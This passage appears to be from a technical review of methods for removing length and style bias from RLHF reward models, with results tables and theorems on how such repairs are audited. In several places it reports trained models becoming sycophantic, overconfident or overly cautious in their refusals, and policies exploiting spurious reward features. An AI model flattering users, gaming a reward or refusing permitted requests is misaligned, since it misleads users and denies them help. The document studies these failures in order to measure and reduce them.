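Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, tested how much six ordinary reward models relied on the prompt. When they blanked the prompt or swapped it for another, the models kept the same preference in over 85% of cases. One model based on Llama 3.1 8B was slightly more accurate with a blank prompt (60.1%) than with the right one (56.3%). The preferred response was the longer one in 59.8% of the test pairs, so always choosing the longer response would have been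 about as accurate. Their remedy, Rc-BT, adds training pairs whose prompts contain length instructions. This should teach the reward model to treat length as something a user can ask for, separate from the quality of the content.

Tie training, counterfactual pairs and SimPO's division by length are also meant to avoid rewarding length, but they change the training data or the policy's loss.

### Fitting the length curve

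A length penalty assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces FiMi-RM, which learns how the bias varies with length and then removes the bias.

Training has three stages. The first fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model $r$, including its length bias. In the second, a small network $f$ receives only the length of each response and learns to produce numbers that correlate as strongly as possible with the rewards. It maximises

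$$\big|\rho\big(r(x,y),\,f(|y|)\big)\big|,$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. In the third stage, the two models take turns, switching every eight steps. The reward model minimises its usual loss plus this correlation, while the small network keeps searching for any dependence on length that remains.

The correlation measures straight-line relationships, but $f$ can take any shape. The best possible $f$ is the average reward at each length, and its correlation with the reward is

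$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid \text{length}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}}.$$

The correlation term is zero only if responses of every length have the same average reward, so it also penalises any advantage that longer responses deserve. Only the ordinary preference loss counteracts this. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer detailed answers.

They trained reward models on HH-RLHF and used them to choose the best of eight responses and to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B, with win rates measured against the model before preference training.

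| | Ordinary reward model | Length penalty | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the preferred response was longer | 80.7% | 79.8% | 78.6% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy when the preferred response was shorter | 56.9% | 59.0% | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Best of eight: length-controlled win rate | 68.3% | 69.2% | 71.4% | 72.6% |
| Best of eight: average tokens | 148 | 144 | 115 | 125 |
| DPO: length-controlled win rate | 58.6% | 57.7% | 58.9% | 62.2% |
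| DPO: average tokens | 254 | 227 | 244 | 174 |

FiMi-RM narrowed the gap between the two accuracies from 24 points to 8, while overall accuracy hardly changed (70.1% before and 69.8% after). The DPO model's answers became almost a third shorter and won more often. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern. FiMi-RM's advantage over ODIN in choosing the best of eight answers is small enough to be due to chance.

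The fitted curve shows why a fixed penalty per token works poorly. Reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes declined slightly. Suppose the bias adds 0.01 points per token for the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A 300-token answer gains one point from its length, but a penalty of 0.01 per token subtracts three.

### Switching off neurons

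Retraining a reward model for every new bias is expensive. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) instead proposes CIRM, which changes some of the model's internal activations while it scores a response.

They begin with 500 examples from RewardBench and five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of the response's words that also appear in the prompt. For each neuron, they calculate the rank correlation between its activation and each feature. They select the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations, and an automated search decides how many to use for each feature. When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM replaces the activations of these neurons with their median values. If $m^{*}$ stands for those fixed values, the comparison becomes

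$$r(x,y_1;\,m^{*}) - r(x,y_2;\,m^{*}).$$

This is meant to estimate how the two scores would differ if the responses had equal amounts of the five features. The intervention changes fewer than 2% of the neurons.

Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with a length penalty and with Huang and colleagues' calibration. The next table shows their results for FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3. The first two columns give accuracy on RM-Bench, which varies the length and formatting of right and wrong answers. The other columns give results for Llama 3 8B Instruct after DPO on pairs that the corrected reward model labelled.

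| Repair | Accuracy, right answer more stylish | Accuracy, wrong answer more stylish | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| Calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

Shinoda and colleagues stress that CIRM avoids the trade-offs of the other methods. It raised both win rates here, but the accuracies and the average length show that it left most of the style bias in place. In all four combinations of reward model and language model they tested, a plain length penalty gave a higher length-controlled win rate than CIRM but a lower ordinary win rate.

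Calibration overcorrected FsfairX. An unbiased reward model would be about equally accurate in both RM-Bench columns, but the calibrated FsfairX was 20 points less accurate when the right answer was the more stylish one. Its overall accuracy was 71.3% both before and after calibration, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed that the bias had reversed. The same calibration worked well on GRM, a smaller reward model, whose accuracies in the two columns were 69.5% and 67.0%.

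### Newer repairs and overcorrection

Most of these methods require the developer to decide in advance which bias to remove. BiasReducer, from Liu and colleagues, prepares a separate correction for each of several features and then chooses among them for each new dataset. It edits only the reward model's last layer, a list of weights $w$ that turns the internal representation of a response into a score. For each feature, it estimates the direction $C$ in which the representation changes as the feature increases, then removes part of the weight along that direction:

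$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C}{C^{\top}C}\,C.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the edit removes the whole component along $C$. BiasReducer uses separate preference data to choose the $\lambda$ that gives the strongest correction without lowering accuracy by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the features, without needing labels, by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each correction would change the scores.

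Combining several corrections raised agreement with human votes by an average of 18 points across five reward models on Liu and colleagues' pairs from Arena, in which people had voted against the more stylish response. The least accurate model improved from 20% to 56%. Accuracy also rose by 8 points on the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer is more stylish. Both tests contain only pairs in which the less stylish response counts as correct, so a reward model that had learned to penalize style would also score well on them.

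The researchers therefore also tested the repaired reward on new responses, by picking the best of several and by training policies with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the resulting responses as less verbose and less sycophantic, with about the same quality. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on stored pairs, although Claude did not rate stated confidence.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) instead changes the training data, by estimating each preference pair's effect on the reward model's behaviour (its susceptibility) and reweighting the pairs before retraining. According to the summary by Lamparth and colleagues, accuracy fell by 44 points on harmless requests where the helpful answer was also more elaborate. The reweighting had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the new reward model tended to favour refusals.

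Bu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with prompts that need long answers. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Bu's team tested an ODIN-style separation of length from quality and length-balanced training data, which Singhal and colleagues had also tried. Both methods reduced the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered accuracy and more than doubled the error rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer answer. PPO with the reward model trained on the balanced data shortened responses from an average of 198 tokens to 125. With GPT-4o as the judge, these responses won 25% of comparisons against an ordinary PPO model's responses and lost 45%.

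Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the separate length head and weights it according to the prompt. The resulting policy wrote slightly shorter answers than an ordinary one (228 tokens against 261) and won 37% of comparisons while losing 28%. These results are from a single run, but they suggest that the right correction depends on the prompt.

### What removing one feature does to the others

Lower quality is one way a repair can go wrong. It can also change traits that the developer never meant to touch. Lamparth and colleagues study this with a simple repair that represents many published methods. They describe each response by a list of features $\phi$, such as length and stated confidence, and approximate the reward on the audit distribution by a weighted sum of them. The best weights, and the repair that removes feature $i$, are

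$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{audit}}[\phi\phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{audit}}[\phi\,r], \qquad r' = r - g_i\,\phi_i.$$

Refitting the weights after the repair gives zero for feature $i$ and leaves the others unchanged, so the repair looks perfectly targeted on the audit distribution.

The trained policy writes responses from a different distribution. The earlier covariance result shows what happens there. Under weak optimisation, removing feature $i$ changes the average of another feature $j$ by about

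$$\Delta_j \approx -\frac{g_i}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\phi_j,\phi_i).$$

Suppose the starting model's longer answers contain more hedging, so length and confidence have a negative covariance. Removing a reward for length then raises confidence, even though the reward model's weight on confidence is unchanged. By the same formula, removing the reward for length lowers true quality if longer answers tend to be better.

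Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by comparing the policy trained on the repaired reward with the one trained on the original.

| Change in true quality | Other spurious features unchanged | At least one other spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

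Overcorrection can happen because the repair was too strong or because it removed a feature that carried real information about quality. A developer can tell which by trying weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality over the unrepaired reward, the full version was too strong. If none does, the feature was useful and rescaling the correction will not help.

The classification can also depend on the audit data used to estimate the repair. A length correction fitted to human labels and one fitted to a language model's labels may have different side effects, even if each removes all dependence on length in its own data.

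### Why fixed test data cannot settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only on the audit distribution can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Their proof gives an example in which all four outcomes produce identical test results.

Each response has three features: length, confidence and quality. The reward is their sum, although only quality matters. On the audit distribution, the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the repair subtracts length and leaves confidence plus quality. Developers then use the repaired reward with four reference policies. The reward model, the repair and the audit responses stay the same each time, so every score computed from them does too. The table uses $\beta = 1$ and reverses the sign of one correlation in the original proof, so that confidence rises.

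| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The theorem applies to ranking accuracy, style-controlled accuracy and any win rate calculated on stored responses. It would hold even if the testers knew the true quality of every audit response, because the audit data contain no information about which features vary together in the reference policy.

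Tests based only on rankings also miss changes in the spread of the rewards. Removing a feature usually changes this spread, which has the same effect as changing $\beta$. The spread can even grow. Suppose length has a weight of 0.5, confidence and quality each have a weight of 1, and length correlates with them at −0.6 and −0.4, respectively. If confidence and quality are uncorrelated, subtracting the length term raises the standard deviation of the reward from 1.12 to 1.41, so the policy moves further from its starting point than it would with length included.

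The theorem does not apply when the audit responses come from the reference policy itself and $\beta$ is known. Testers can then weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy will do. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.04$, fewer than 1 in 100 reference responses were as long as the trained policy's average, so the estimate would depend on very few responses.

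Fixed tests can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained policies against ten reward models of varying quality. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-$N$ selection and 0.61 with those of PPO. A developer can reasonably use such a score to shortlist reward models, but not to confirm that a particular repair worked.

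A matching theorem states what is enough to classify a repair's outcome: responses from the policies trained before and after the repair, a measure of true quality, and the average of every spurious feature in both sets of responses. These quantities define the outcomes, so the theorem is close to true by definition, and its value lies in the advice that follows from it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each repair with best-of-$N$ selection or a short training run, on at least two unrelated starting models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. The same test works for DPO, since it requires only the two trained policies.

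Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena fall outside the impossibility theorem because they judge new responses from the trained model, so they can detect some failures that a fixed test would miss. But they report one overall result and don't measure how the model's other spurious features changed, so they can't separate a clean success from a contaminated one, or substitution from overcorrection. Neither adjusts for confidence, so a repair that makes a model more confident could raise its win rate even as accuracy falls. The control for length is also incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues point to a model whose length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the length requested in its instructions changed.

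### Shorter answers and more confidence

To test for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO and a recent reward model from the Skywork series. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and trained four models with each penalty, changing only the random seed.

They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. For each TriviaQA question, the model also output an estimate of how likely its answer was to be right.

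| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Right answers abandoned after a challenge | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended and did no damage on the multiple-choice test. But on open questions, the model with the strongest penalty was wrong more often and slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a worse guide to accuracy. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without a penalty did not cause these problems, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain them. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model gave up a right answer when challenged,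 showed no clear trend.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as harmful bias substitution. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models tend to score confident answers more highly. This explanation is plausible, but lost accuracy seems to have been the larger problem. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points without the penalty to 43 with the strongest one, with 15 points of the increase coming from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. The penalty may have damaged the model's answers in some other way, with the rise in confidence as a minor side effect. The researchers did not directly test whether the reward model favoured stated confidence in the trained policy's responses. They also did not check whether the penalised models refused more questions, although they consider this unlikely.

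The size of the damage is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and the results at the middle penalty could be due to chance. The experiment shows that a length penalty can lower accuracy, but not how often it does, because it used only one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. A much larger model might keep its accuracy when it shortens its answers.

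### Traits that change together

Other evidence links length to agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where the forum's users had said the poster was in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and posts. Agreement may need less explanation than criticism, in which case a length penalty could favour flattery. But this is only a correlation, and when the models were asked separately for a simple verdict, siding with the poster was not reliably related to the length of the original response.

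Ibrahim and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) found a similar combination of changes after training for a different trait. Lamparth and colleagues report that models trained to sound warmer became more sycophantic and their responses shrank from 877 to 734 characters. They also describe an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which PPO with a length penalty eventually led to overly cautious refusals. The same kind of penalty may therefore have different side effects in different models.

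Changing the prompt can have side effects too. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) found that asking a model to be concise changed other traits, including how expert it seemed. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so this effect doesn't depend on a faulty reward. The model may already associate brevity with a less expert style, or judges may see short answers as less expert regardless of their content.

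### Testing published repairs again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published fixes, Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' removal of a length direction. They generated 64 responses to each prompt with a small Llama model and used five reward models to choose the best one, before and after applying each fix.

On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled the responses to all prompts. But using a reward model to pick the best response only involves comparing answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on school mathematics.

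Length and reward can be uncorrelated across a set of responses even when the longer response to each prompt scores higher. For example, two responses to one prompt might have 100 and 200 tokens and score 1 and 2, while two responses to another prompt have 200 and 300 tokens and score 0 and 1.

After calibration, the length-controlled win rate against the uncalibrated choices was slightly below 50% for two reward models, slightly above it for two and about even for the fifth. One model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the length direction improved the win rate for four reward models but lowered it to 46.2% for the other. The researchers, three of whom had helped develop this second method, did not tune the calibration for each reward model. Most of the differences are also small, so the results are better evidence that a method's effect varies between reward models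 than that one method is better.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two comes from the new tests. Twelve others, including ODIN, FiMi-RM and Rc-BT, reported better results from the trained policy but did not track enough other features to rule out that the bias had moved to one of them. The remaining 13 did not isolate the repair's effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 met the standard for certifying a successful repair.

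The repairs may still have worked, since the standard is new and demanding and much of the evidence is open to interpretation. For instance, Park and colleagues considered the effect of their DPO length penalty on win rate insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues point to one setting on Reddit summaries where the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%. With 256 comparisons per model, that drop is about 2.5 standard errors, which would be unusual in a single test but less so among a dozen.

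The standard compares only averages, so it would not detect a model becoming more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones by the same amount. It also counts any change in another spurious feature as contamination or substitution, even if the change is an improvement. In the original version of the proof, the second feature becomes less common after the repair, yet two of the four cases still count as contaminated success and substitution.

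Most importantly, testers can only check the features on their list. Lamparth and colleagues accept that even a perfect result would show only that no measured feature had changed. With a longer list, testers would catch more side effects but also get more false alarms. With 20 independent features and the usual 5% threshold, a harmless repair would appear to change at least one feature 64% of the time.
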